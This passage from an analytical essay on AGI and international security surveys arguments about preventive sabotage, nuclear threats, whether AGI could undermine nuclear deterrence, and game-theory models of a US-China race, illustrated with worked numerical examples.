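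Some methods are also so cheap that a low chance of success would not deter a state from trying them. If a cheap cyberattack has a one in ten chance of working, an attacker that makes ten independent attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But each attempt also makes the victim more likely to discover the campaign.

### Nuclear threats

An explicit nuclear threat to make a rival stop its AI project would be near the extreme end of Mueller's range. The "coercive threats" on his list are broad enough to cover this, but he does not mention it in the September chapter. He discusses nuclear weapons there mostly in terms of how they would help the state under attack.

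Mueller is fairly reassuring about the danger of an attack on America's AI sector. The sector is so large that crippling it by bombing would take more than "a few low-casualty pinpricks", and an attack on that scale would risk nuclear retaliation. He thinks China is protected in much the same way, despite its smaller nuclear arsenal. Some attacks, however, would be too small or too ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response. Mueller is certain that such a threshold exists, but warns that neither the attacker nor the victim is likely to know exactly where it is.

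He gives no estimate of how likely a losing state would be to make a nuclear threat, but his general view of war suggests he would think it unlikely. He expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter because the losses they would bring are so clear, and he says leaders tend to avoid risks they know to be large. He worries more about limited and deniable attacks.

Mueller observes that threats of nuclear retaliation can work even when they are hard to believe, because people take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. But forcing a rival to abandon AGI would be harder than deterring an attack, because the rival would have to publicly give up something it considered immensely valuable and then prove that it was not continuing in secret.

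The historical evidence that such threats work is weak. In November 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France unless they ended their invasion of Egypt. They agreed to a ceasefire the next day, but most historians give more credit to American financial pressure on Britain. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to make another state change its behaviour. They found that threats from nuclear powers were no more likely to succeed than those from other states.

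A nuclear threat seems more plausible in a war that began for other reasons. Mueller notes that if the United States and China fought over Taiwan, either might threaten or attack the other's AI sector to coerce the other side or weaken its economy and army. Each government would already be watching for signs of nuclear escalation, and a threat against data centres might be hard to separate from the rest of the war.

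A losing state could also rely more heavily on its nuclear weapons without threatening anyone directly. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automating nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", which was designed to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Such a system could restore a frightened government's confidence that it could strike back, but it would also leave people less time to correct a false alarm.

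### What uncertainty does

Leaders would have to choose among these responses without knowing what AGI could do or when it would arrive. According to RAND's summary of Mueller's argument, this uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large or near the danger is.

Both effects can operate at once, because some responses bring much smaller losses than others, so uncertainty favours small attacks over large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival's AGI will cause a loss of 100. Quiet sabotage has a 10 per cent chance of preventing that loss but would itself bring an expected loss of 1. A missile strike has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it but would bring an expected loss of 30. Sabotage would then prevent an expected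 loss of 2 (100 × 0.20 × 0.10), which is more than it would bring. The strike would prevent an expected loss of 10, far less than it would bring. If the leader became certain of the danger, the strike would prevent an expected loss of 50 and sabotage only 10. The strike would then be the better choice, with a net benefit of 20 compared with 9 for sabotage.

Mueller warns that even small attacks are dangerous because they can lead to a small war, which can turn into a big one. He advises strategists against secretly attacking a serious rival unless they are prepared for the attack to be exposed.

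Uncertainty can also cause war through overconfidence. Rendall and colleagues point out that two rivals could both believe they had a good chance of winning. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, since a government might enter a confrontation without knowing its systems were already compromised.

Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that fights because it sees no better choice. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. Japan had a clear deadline because it was running out of oil. Chinese leaders would have no deadline that clear, so they would have to convince themselves that the American lead was decisive and permanent. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider an all-out race dangerous when leaders expect that kind of advantage.

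## Whether AGI could undo nuclear deterrence

A leader who thinks a rival's AGI will leave his country defenceless has a strong reason to gamble on war. James Fearon, a Stanford University political scientist who is not on RAND's staff, argues that this fear is probably mistaken if the country has nuclear weapons. RAND and Perry World House commissioned his chapter, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", for their September 2025 collection.

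Fearon expects AGI to change armies and economies, but he doubts that it would help its owner take much territory from a nuclear-armed state. He therefore considers wonder weapons and systemic shifts, the first two of Mitre and Predd's problems, too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or an attack on a rival's laboratories. He worries more about terrorists who use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons, and about propaganda that makes people distrust one another and their governments. He thinks Washington and Beijing might cooperate against the terrorists, as Washington and Moscow once did against the spread of nuclear weapons. But biological research would be much harder to police because it has so many peaceful uses.

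### What nuclear weapons changed

Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in explaining the nuclear revolution. Schelling stressed in 1966 that a state can use nuclear weapons on an enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army, so even a country that has lost every battle can destroy the victor's cities. Many people instead attribute the revolution to the size of the explosions.

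Fearon's example is North Korea. It has less than half as many people as South Korea, 7 per cent as many as the United States and 2 per cent as many as China, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make the Kim family give up theirs.

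The example is imperfect because North Korea deterred an American attack in 1994 with artillery alone. Fearon acknowledges in a note that Seoul is vulnerable to conventional missiles too. Russia may be a better case. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters the Russians care about enough. Russia would still have its missiles if AGI made the American economy 30 times the size of Russia's.

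Nuclear deterrence does not protect everything a state values. Fearon accepts that better weapons could help a state seize marginal territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and that AGI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers generally do not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They think that if China won the race to AGI, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

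### Bidding in nuclear risk

Nuclear powers can still have serious crises, which Fearon compares to auctions. In a conventional war, as in a wrestling match, size, strength and skill decide the outcome even if the weaker side cares more about winning. In a nuclear crisis, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons, and the weaker side can keep bidding after its army has lost. Kim Jong Un, for instance, plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

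An example with invented numbers, not Fearon's, shows how the weaker side can win. Two nuclear-armed states claim the same island. The stronger would lose 20 by giving it up and the weaker would lose 60, perhaps because its government has staked its reputation on the island. Either state would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war.

highest risk a state should accept = loss from backing down ÷ loss from nuclear war

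The stronger state should accept a risk of up to 2 per cent and the weaker up to 6 per cent. If the weaker state puts its missile forces on alert and sends ships into the stronger state's path, raising the chance of nuclear war to 3 per cent, the stronger should give up the island. The formula does not include its larger army and economy. But the weaker state has won by running a 3 per cent risk of destruction, and if such crises were common, about one in 33 would end in nuclear war. Leaders must also guess each other's limits, and two who guess wrong could both raise the risk far too high.

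Fearon argues that to repeal the nuclear revolution AGI would have to provide either a disarming first strike or a perfect or nearly perfect defence. The formula suggests that a less effective defence could still matter. If AGI gave the stronger state a shield that cut its loss in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 300, the highest risk of war it would accept would rise to 6.7 per cent, more than its rival would accept over the island. Imposing a demand that threatened the weaker state's survival would be much harder. If the weaker state would lose 600 by giving in, it would accept a 60 per cent risk. With its own stake still at 20, the stronger state would accept as much risk only if the shield prevented about 97 per cent of the damage. An imperfect shield might therefore let the stronger state win disputes over its rival's outlying claims but not impose demands that threatened the rival's survival.

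### Why a disarming strike is so hard

Fearon complains that arguments about AGI often resemble Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. One person supposes that AGI could seize control of a country's nuclear command system, and another replies that the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. The first then supposes that AGI could brainwash the officers who run the system. Fearon has no answer to that, but doubts nuclear weapons would be among the world's five worst problems if it happened.

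He argues that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it at once, everywhere. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He therefore asks what AGI could not do. It could not send anything faster than light. It also could not predict where a general would attack if the general decided by tossing a coin in private, because it would lack the information needed to work out how the coin would land.

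A splendid first strike would be difficult because the attacker would have to find and destroy every missile submarine, mobile launcher and bomber at about the same time, along with any weapons buried or hidden elsewhere. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as intended. Nobody could rehearse the attack against the real enemy, so Fearon cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success.

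Suppose, again with numbers that are not Fearon's, that the plan has 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, and that a single failure ruins the attack. The chance that every step works is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent.

Real steps would not be independent. If most failures had a common cause, such as a fault in software that every missile used, they would tend to happen together, and the whole plan would succeed more often. If all the steps either failed together or not at all, the plan would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker could also give every step a backup. If the backups were equally reliable and failed independently, they would also raise the plan's chance of success to 99.9 per cent. So a large number of steps does not by itself make the strike impossible.

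A bigger obstacle is that the attacker would struggle to know how reliable each step is. The plan succeeds in about 90 per cent of attempts if each step works 99.99 per cent of the time, but in fewer than 1 per cent if each works 99.5 per cent of the time. A planner would need many realistic trials to tell these cases apart, and the enemy would be trying to make the steps fail. A decoy that fooled one sensor would probably fool others of the same type, and backups might fail for the same reason as the originals. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

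A cyberattack might avoid some of these steps by disabling the communications leaders use to order a launch. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered. The defender could isolate its systems more strictly from outside networks and combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes, which no amount of computation can break.

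Fearon lists other countermeasures for a state that feels exposed:

- It could build large numbers of decoys.
- It could hide weapons in the ocean, in remote orbits or in the enemy's own country.
- It could use new means of delivery, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances.
- It could move its missile submarines to large inland lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships and submarines that hunt them (a suggestion from a colleague, Andrew Lim).

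Some of these measures would be more dangerous than the problem they are meant to solve. A government that found a foreign nuclear bomb in one of its cities might reasonably think an attack had begun. Putting nuclear weapons in orbit would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The less provocative measures, such as decoys and better codes, are more convincing.

### Geist on the limits of computers

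*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) drew on workshops with nuclear and AI specialists and warned that AI could undermine nuclear stability by 2040. Geist and Lohn thought AI's effect would depend at least as much on what adversaries believed it could do as on what it could do. By 2023, in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, RAND researcher Edward Geist had come to doubt that AI would make possible a "splendid" first strike, one that destroys an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

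*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), Stanford scholar Herbert Lin's review of the book, sets out the book's two main reasons, one of which is that the data may be wrong. Sensors break and spies plant false reports, so an attacker needs a theory of which data to ignore. That theory cannot come from the data, because any data used to test it might be wrong too. Geist said in a radio interview carried by KBIA (2023) that nobody can make up for missing knowledge "just by buying a bigger computer".

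The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. To find hidden weapons, a computer has to combine reports from many sensors and decide which ones refer to the same object. Extra sensors rule out some mistakes, but they can increase the work faster than anyone can add computing power. Geist argues that the work may become intractable, meaning that no computer could finish it in time to be useful.

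In a simplified version of the problem, which is not Geist's, a radar satellite and a sonar network each report 30 objects. There are about 2.7 × 10³² ways to pair the two lists, but a computer does not have to try them all, because there is a fast method for finding the best pairing. With a third list of 30 objects from another sensor, the number of combinations rises to about 7 × 10⁶⁴, and no known method is fast in every case. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but this depends on the unproven conjecture that P does not equal NP.

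Lin admires the book but adds two qualifications: the result applies to the worst possible case, and real battlefields may be easier; and a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer with much less work than the best one. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and denies that complexity theory sets any practical limit on what AI can do, because the theory's results mainly concern fully general methods and how they behave as problems grow. An attacker could do without a general method, since it would need to find only one country's submarines and launchers, and only once.

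Because of these objections, complexity theory alone cannot guarantee that nuclear forces would survive. But a nearly optimal answer is much less useful here than in most fields. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that found 11 of 12 submarines would have failed. The defender also has some control over how hard the problem is. Another review of the book, in Insight Turkey, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would combine false signals, AI-generated fakes and deceived radars to exploit an enemy's blind spots. According to Lin, Geist thinks AI would be most useful to the side that is hiding, because it knows its own weaknesses and can test its tricks in simulations before the attacker sees them.

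The historical record also supports Geist. Lin repeats Geist's quotation from General Ronald Fogelman, the American air force chief, who predicted in 1996 that it would become possible in the first quarter of the new century to find, track and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That quarter-century has ended, and armies still hide from one another. Geist also co-wrote the January 2026 study that advised the US military to invest in deception, according to RAND's list of his publications, *Edward Geist*.

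In 2025 Geist and Alvin Moon extended the argument from nuclear targeting to AGI in general in a RAND working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. They offer a preliminary framework for identifying limits that apply to any machine, based on computational complexity and the laws of physics. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists similar limits. A superintelligence could not send information faster than light or store unlimited information in a finite space. It would work from imprecise measurements and incomplete knowledge. It would also have to wait for the results of experiments it could not simulate accurately, such as those involving weather, living things, economies or societies.

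Limits of this kind mean that AGI could not do everything, but most are too loose to settle whether it could find a submarine. No law of physics prevents a machine from detecting a large steel object a few hundred metres under water. Whether anyone could do it reliably, across a whole ocean and against an enemy trying to prevent it, depends on engineering and money.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

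Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely than a splendid first strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons sent part of the way round the earth in orbit can change direction in flight. If they do so at random, the defender cannot predict where they will go. Cheap decoys multiply the number of objects the defender has to track. An attacker that feared AGI might take over its missiles in flight could set their targets before launch and have no further contact with the missiles, though it could not then call them back.

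A missile shield would also leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks small nuclear devices could be smuggled in the same way as drugs, which enter countries in large amounts despite strong efforts to stop them. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields there. Robot submarines released from merchant ships could carry bombs to ports. Fearon seems to doubt that AGI would detect every such attempt.

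Fearon considers the first strike and the defence separately, but the two are much more dangerous together, as the example of 100 missiles showed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post that takes the prospect of superintelligence more seriously than Fearon does, calls a combined attack plausible, although either part alone would probably fail.

### Would the weaker state have time?

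Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed challenge to Fearon's conclusion. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, because so much of that cost comes from paying engineers, lawyers and administrators. A country with a large lead in AI could then build several enormous systems at once, and its rival could not afford the countermeasures.

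The systems Pimpale describes might include radar satellites that look for the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface, satellites with lasers that search the water down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones that follow whatever the satellites find. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop any missiles that escaped the first strike. Missiles accurate to within a few metres could carry small warheads that produced little fallout, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Pimpale fears this would weaken the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons.

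Pimpale's figures support a smaller change than he predicts. His example is a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. He supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold cut he forecasts would bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up between about half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to make manufacturing much cheaper. Pimpale expects some savings there too, and larger ones in defence, where regulation and security clearances raise costs.

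An interceptor in orbit is also useful only when it is near the launch. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile reliably. They would cost $160 million at Pimpale's lowest price, and an enemy could still overwhelm them by launching many missiles together from one place.

Submarines would also be hard to find for other reasons. Winter-Levy tells 80,000 Hours that radar works poorly under water, that the oceans are getting noisier while submarines get quieter, and that most underwater drones cannot stay out for long. A navy can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

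Winter-Levy does not rule out short periods of vulnerability, because there has already been one. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The United States did not attack, and to do so it would have had to destroy the Soviet Union's land-based missiles and bombers as well.

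Most of this disagreement is about time. Fearon and Geist assume that a threatened state will respond, as states have before, and that it can do so quickly enough. Lin gives the example of bombers, whose crews responded to radar by jamming it, dropping strips of metal foil and flying low. But those crews had years to adapt. A modern missile submarine takes many years to build and is meant to serve for about 40 years, so a sudden advance in detection could make a whole fleet vulnerable before its owner could replace it.

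The danger depends on which country has fallen behind. According to the forum post, the United States probably could not disarm China even if it reached AGI first, because China has its own AI industry and could use it to protect its forces. Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its weapons might only delay its decline. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or dominate. This reasonably reconciles the two sides. Fearon's argument is strong for the United States and China, the two countries most likely to race for AGI, but it weakens as the technology gap between rivals grows.

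### Fear, speed and ambiguity

If AGI made existing nuclear forces more vulnerable, Fearon expects that states would build new ones to restore their ability to retaliate, in an arms race that would be costly and perhaps dangerous. He thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a premeditated nuclear first strike just because the odds have improved. The greater danger is reciprocal fear in a severe crisis, when each side may strike because it thinks the other is about to. A small improvement in one country's ability to strike first can make this fear worse in both.

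Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might let more people order a nuclear launch, so that AGI-guided drones could not paralyse its forces by killing the president. Other states might build "dead hand" systems that fired automatically unless someone sent a coded message at regular intervals. Either step would make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

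In "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", a chapter in the same collection, Miles Brundage is much more worried than Fearon. He argues that a state which believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent could feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first", even with incomplete information. The United States and the Soviet Union needed years of strategic thinking, diplomacy and talks between their armed forces to reach a fairly stable balance, but AI could change a country's position within weeks or months. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so fast that a conflict escalates before anyone can stop it.

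Fearon and Brundage could both be right, because a leader can act on a belief that turns out to be false. For Brundage, a state would strike first to stop its rival from developing or using the AI that threatened that state. But a nuclear attack would be suicidal as long as the rival could still retaliate. A state that feared for its deterrent would have better reasons to sabotage the rival's AI project, build more missiles or put its forces on higher alert. Pimpale expects pressure for all three to begin before anyone finishes building the new systems. The imperative to strike first that Brundage describes is most plausible once a crisis has begun, which is also when Fearon sees the most danger.

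Brundage proposes minimum safety and security standards that states would check by tracking advanced chips and auditing the most powerful AI systems. States that complied could get better access to technology, and those that did not could lose access to chips or face sanctions. In extreme cases a coalition might threaten military action. Brundage admits that this may look close to the preemptive strike he wants to avoid. He says the difference is that the target would have broken well-defined rules, though that would mean little to a government that had never accepted them.

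In her chapter "Racing Toward Clarity", Sarah Kreps thinks the danger comes more from ambiguity than from speed. She points to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She fears similar crises if everyone expects AGI for a long time and nobody can tell who is close to it.

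Kreps hopes governments will use AGI to model how a rival would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to both economies. If governments and companies tested their separate systems in similar ways, rivals might reach roughly the same forecasts. She accepts that AGI could make errors or reinforce mistaken assumptions, and that leaders might trust it too much.

Her case for speed assumes that governments can roughly gauge their rivals' progress from published tests, the scale of computing and energy use. She concedes that a state that reveals its progress may suffer if its rival does not, and that China might prefer secrecy. Without that openness, faster development would shorten the ambiguous period but leave less time to correct mistakes and to build the new submarines and decoys on which Fearon's confidence depends. Openness therefore contributes more to stability in her argument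 than speed does, and governments could pursue it without racing.

### Nuclear threats before and after AGI

Fearon's argument implies that a state losing the race has less reason to attack if its nuclear forces will survive a rival's AGI, because it can lose the race without losing its independence. It also keeps the means to make credible nuclear threats. Fearon says a nuclear state could answer any coercive demand on a sufficiently important matter by raising the risk of nuclear war or by using a few weapons. He has in mind a state resisting pressure from an AGI-enabled rival, but the same weapons would also allow it to demand that the rival stop its AGI project.

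The island example suggests when such a demand might succeed. If a state would lose markets and influence worth 50 by losing the race, it should accept a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war to prevent this. A rival that valued its AGI project at 100 would accept 10 per cent and could ignore the threat. But a state that expected the rival's AGI to end its independence, a loss of 600, would accept 60 per cent, and the rival should then back down. A nuclear threat to stop AGI is therefore most credible when it comes from leaders who reject Fearon's view and expect a rival's AGI to end their state's independence.

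Survivability also affects when a state would make its threats. A state that trusts its deterrent can wait, because it will still be able to threaten retaliation after its rival has AGI, and by then it will know what the rival wants, whereas one that expects to lose its deterrent has to make its threats while they still work. Pimpale similarly thinks that sabotage and attacks on data centres would help the weaker state only if they came before its rival had trained sufficiently capable AI. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they expect of AGI. Leaders who expected to lose their deterrent would therefore be under pressure to act early, even if their submarines were never in danger.

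## Game-theory models of the race

Two governments can each act sensibly, given what they expect of the other, and still leave both countries worse off than if both had held back. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how this can happen. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950 and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named.

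### The prisoner's dilemma

The police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each can stay silent or betray the other. *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness* (Levinson, 2026) gives the following payoffs, with suspect A's first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B stays silent | B betrays A |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A betrays B | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

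If A expects B to stay silent, A gets 3 by staying silent but 5 by betraying B. If A expects B to betray, A gets 0 by staying silent and 1 by betraying B. Betrayal is better either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. B reasons in the same way, so both betray and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed silent. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. A promise to stay silent would not help, because each would still gain by breaking it.

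Any situation with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma, and small changes to the payoffs can turn it into a different game. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of two countries deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a country that builds alone can take 2 from the other. Both therefore build, and both end up 1 worse off than if neither had.

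According to the post, the choice of whether to use the weapons is a different game, which resembles a stag hunt if each country could destroy the other. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each will hunt the stag if he expects the other to, and a rabbit if he doesn't. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt rabbits, and both hunters prefer the first.

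### Speed or caution

Abraham and colleagues model the race to AGI as a choice between two speeds. Two identical countries, standing for the United States and China, each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. Four quantities determine the result:

- A is the value of getting AGI first.
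- B is the value of coming second and adopting what the other country built.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than a half.
- c is the cost of the added danger, which both countries bear if either accelerates.

Two countries that choose the same pace have an even chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, and each added percentage point is worth 1 per cent of the difference between A and B.

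gain from accelerating = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is smaller, the game is a coordination game like the stag hunt, with one equilibrium where both countries hold back and another where both accelerate.

Abraham and colleagues use only symbols, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a cautious country has a 30 per cent chance of beating a rival that accelerates. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 60, or 12.

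| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoffs if c is 5 | Payoffs if c is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 70, 70 | 70, 70 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 77, 53 | 62, 38 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 53, 77 | 38, 62 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 65, 65 | 50, 50 |

When the penalty for danger is 5, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both end up with a payoff of 65 instead of the 70 they would get if both were cautious. When the penalty is 20, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival lowers its own payoff from 70 to 62, so neither has a reason to accelerate if the other is cautious.

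Abraham and colleagues summarize their result as a comparison between the benefits of coming first and the risks of hurrying, but their formula allows restraint in more cases than that summary suggests. In the example, mutual caution is stable even though coming first is worth 60 more than coming second, three times the loss of 20. Hurrying only improves the odds of winning, and since x lies between 0 and 0.5, the gain from it is always less than half the difference between A and B. A danger that causes a loss of half that difference is therefore enough to make restraint possible.

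Restraint is still not certain. Given these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by c. In the example, that threshold is 12 ÷ 20, or 60 per cent. If c were 40, it would be 30 per cent. Inspections and shared information matter because they can raise a government's confidence above the threshold. Abraham and colleagues conclude that aligned incentives will produce cooperation only with reliable ways to verify it.

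*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) calls mutual restraint on frontier AI the rational choice for each state. In Abraham and colleagues' model, such restraint is rational only if the danger is large enough and each government has enough confidence in the other.

Mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium in the model because the model assumes that once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost c, so the other adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. Suppose one country accelerating lowers each side's payoff by 5, as before, but two lower it by 20. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get 53 by holding back and 50 by accelerating, so it should hold back.

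This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic under their own assumptions, but changing this one assumption is enough to produce it. The change matters because in chicken each side gains by convincing the other that it will not stop. A government might announce a huge AGI programme that it could not easily cancel, hoping its rival would give way. If both governments did this at once, they would get the outcome both liked least.

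### A race with many rounds

Governments can revise their plans every year, and this repetition can help them cooperate because each can punish the other later for a betrayal. Repetition does not help if both know which round is the last. Both betray in that round because neither can be punished afterward. Since both will betray in the last round anyway, the threat of punishment has no effect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

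In Abraham and colleagues' repeated version, nobody knows when the race will end. AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and its arrival ends the game. Until then, countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets C if both hold back and D if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone gets F. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, mutual caution is stable when:

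((1 − p) ÷ p) × (gain from accelerating − c) < C − F

In the example where accelerating gains 12 and the danger subtracts 5, caution has to earn about 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and 7 more if the chance is 50 per cent. That is hard to achieve, since a country that accelerates will probably also get better commercial AI sooner.

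Countries that can react to each other do better. Under a strategy called the grim trigger, both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The condition for cooperation becomes:

c + (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p) × gain from accelerating + p × (F − D)

The left side is what a country that cheats loses over the rest of the race, and the right side is what it gains in the one round before its rival responds. If interim returns are the same at either pace, the condition reduces to c > (1 − p) × gain. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI each round, a country that cheats gains only 1.2 and loses 5, so cooperation holds, even though the same numbers produced a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once. Cooperation breaks down when the chance of AGI in a round rises above about 42 per cent.

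Slow detection has a similar effect. If a country can accelerate in secret for several rounds, whether it gains from cheating depends on the chance that AGI arrives before its rival finds out. At 10 per cent a round, that chance is 41 per cent over five rounds and 47 per cent over six. In this example, the country gains from cheating if the cheating stays hidden for six rounds.

Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of AGI, but acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge grows. If it does, and both governments expect their agreement to collapse once AGI is close, they also expect to face the danger eventually, so the threat of collapse no longer deters either of them from breaking the agreement. The agreement could then unravel years before AGI is near, much as cooperation does in a game with a known last round. Agreements made while AGI seems distant would therefore need inspections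 that still work when it is close.

### From racing to sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Philip Root, 2026) models a more hostile choice for the United States and China. Game theory developed alongside nuclear strategy, and Root proposes to use it in the same way for AGI, starting with a simple game and adding one complication at a time. In the first game, each country chooses once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

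The payoffs in the following examples are invented, not Root's. Suppose each country gets 60 if both cooperate and 30 if each sabotages the other. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 80, because it takes over markets the rival would have won, and the victim gets 10. Each country does better by choosing sabotage, whether its rival cooperates (80 rather than 60) or sabotages (30 rather than 10). Both therefore choose sabotage and get 30 each, half the growth they would have had if both had cooperated.

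Root then adds wonder weapons, which make competition fiercer. Suppose such a weapon would raise a country's payoff by 100 if it alone had the weapon, and lower its rival's by 100. If a country that sabotages alone is 50 percentage points more likely than its victim to get the weapon, the saboteur's payoff rises by 50 and the victim's falls by 50. When both countries make the same choice, they are equally likely to get the weapon, so the expected gains and losses cancel out.

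| | Both cooperate | One sabotages alone (saboteur, victim) | Both sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | 60, 60 | 80, 10 | 30, 30 |
| Growth and a possible wonder weapon | 60, 60 | 130, −40 | 30, 30 |

The equilibrium is still mutual sabotage, but leaving it has become much harder. The gain from betraying a cooperative rival has risen from 20 to 70, and so has the loss from trusting a hostile one. Even a government with no wish to dominate anyone would need much stronger assurances before it gave up sabotage.

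Root finds that repeating the game also worsens the rivalry, which is surprising because repetition usually makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma. One possible reason, based on the invented payoffs, is that cooperation under a grim trigger lasts only if another round is likely enough to follow.

lowest chance of another round = (payoff for betraying − payoff for cooperating) ÷ (payoff for betraying − payoff if both betray)

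The figure is 20 ÷ 50, or 40 per cent, with growth alone, and 70 ÷ 100, or 70 per cent, with the wonder weapon. A weapon that ended the contest would also make another round less likely. Repetition would then give each country many opportunities to betray the other and little fear of punishment. A country might also use the gains from one round to improve its chances in the next. Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about repetition because in their model AGI can be many rounds away, and caution can bring large benefits in the meantime.

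### Strikes and retaliation

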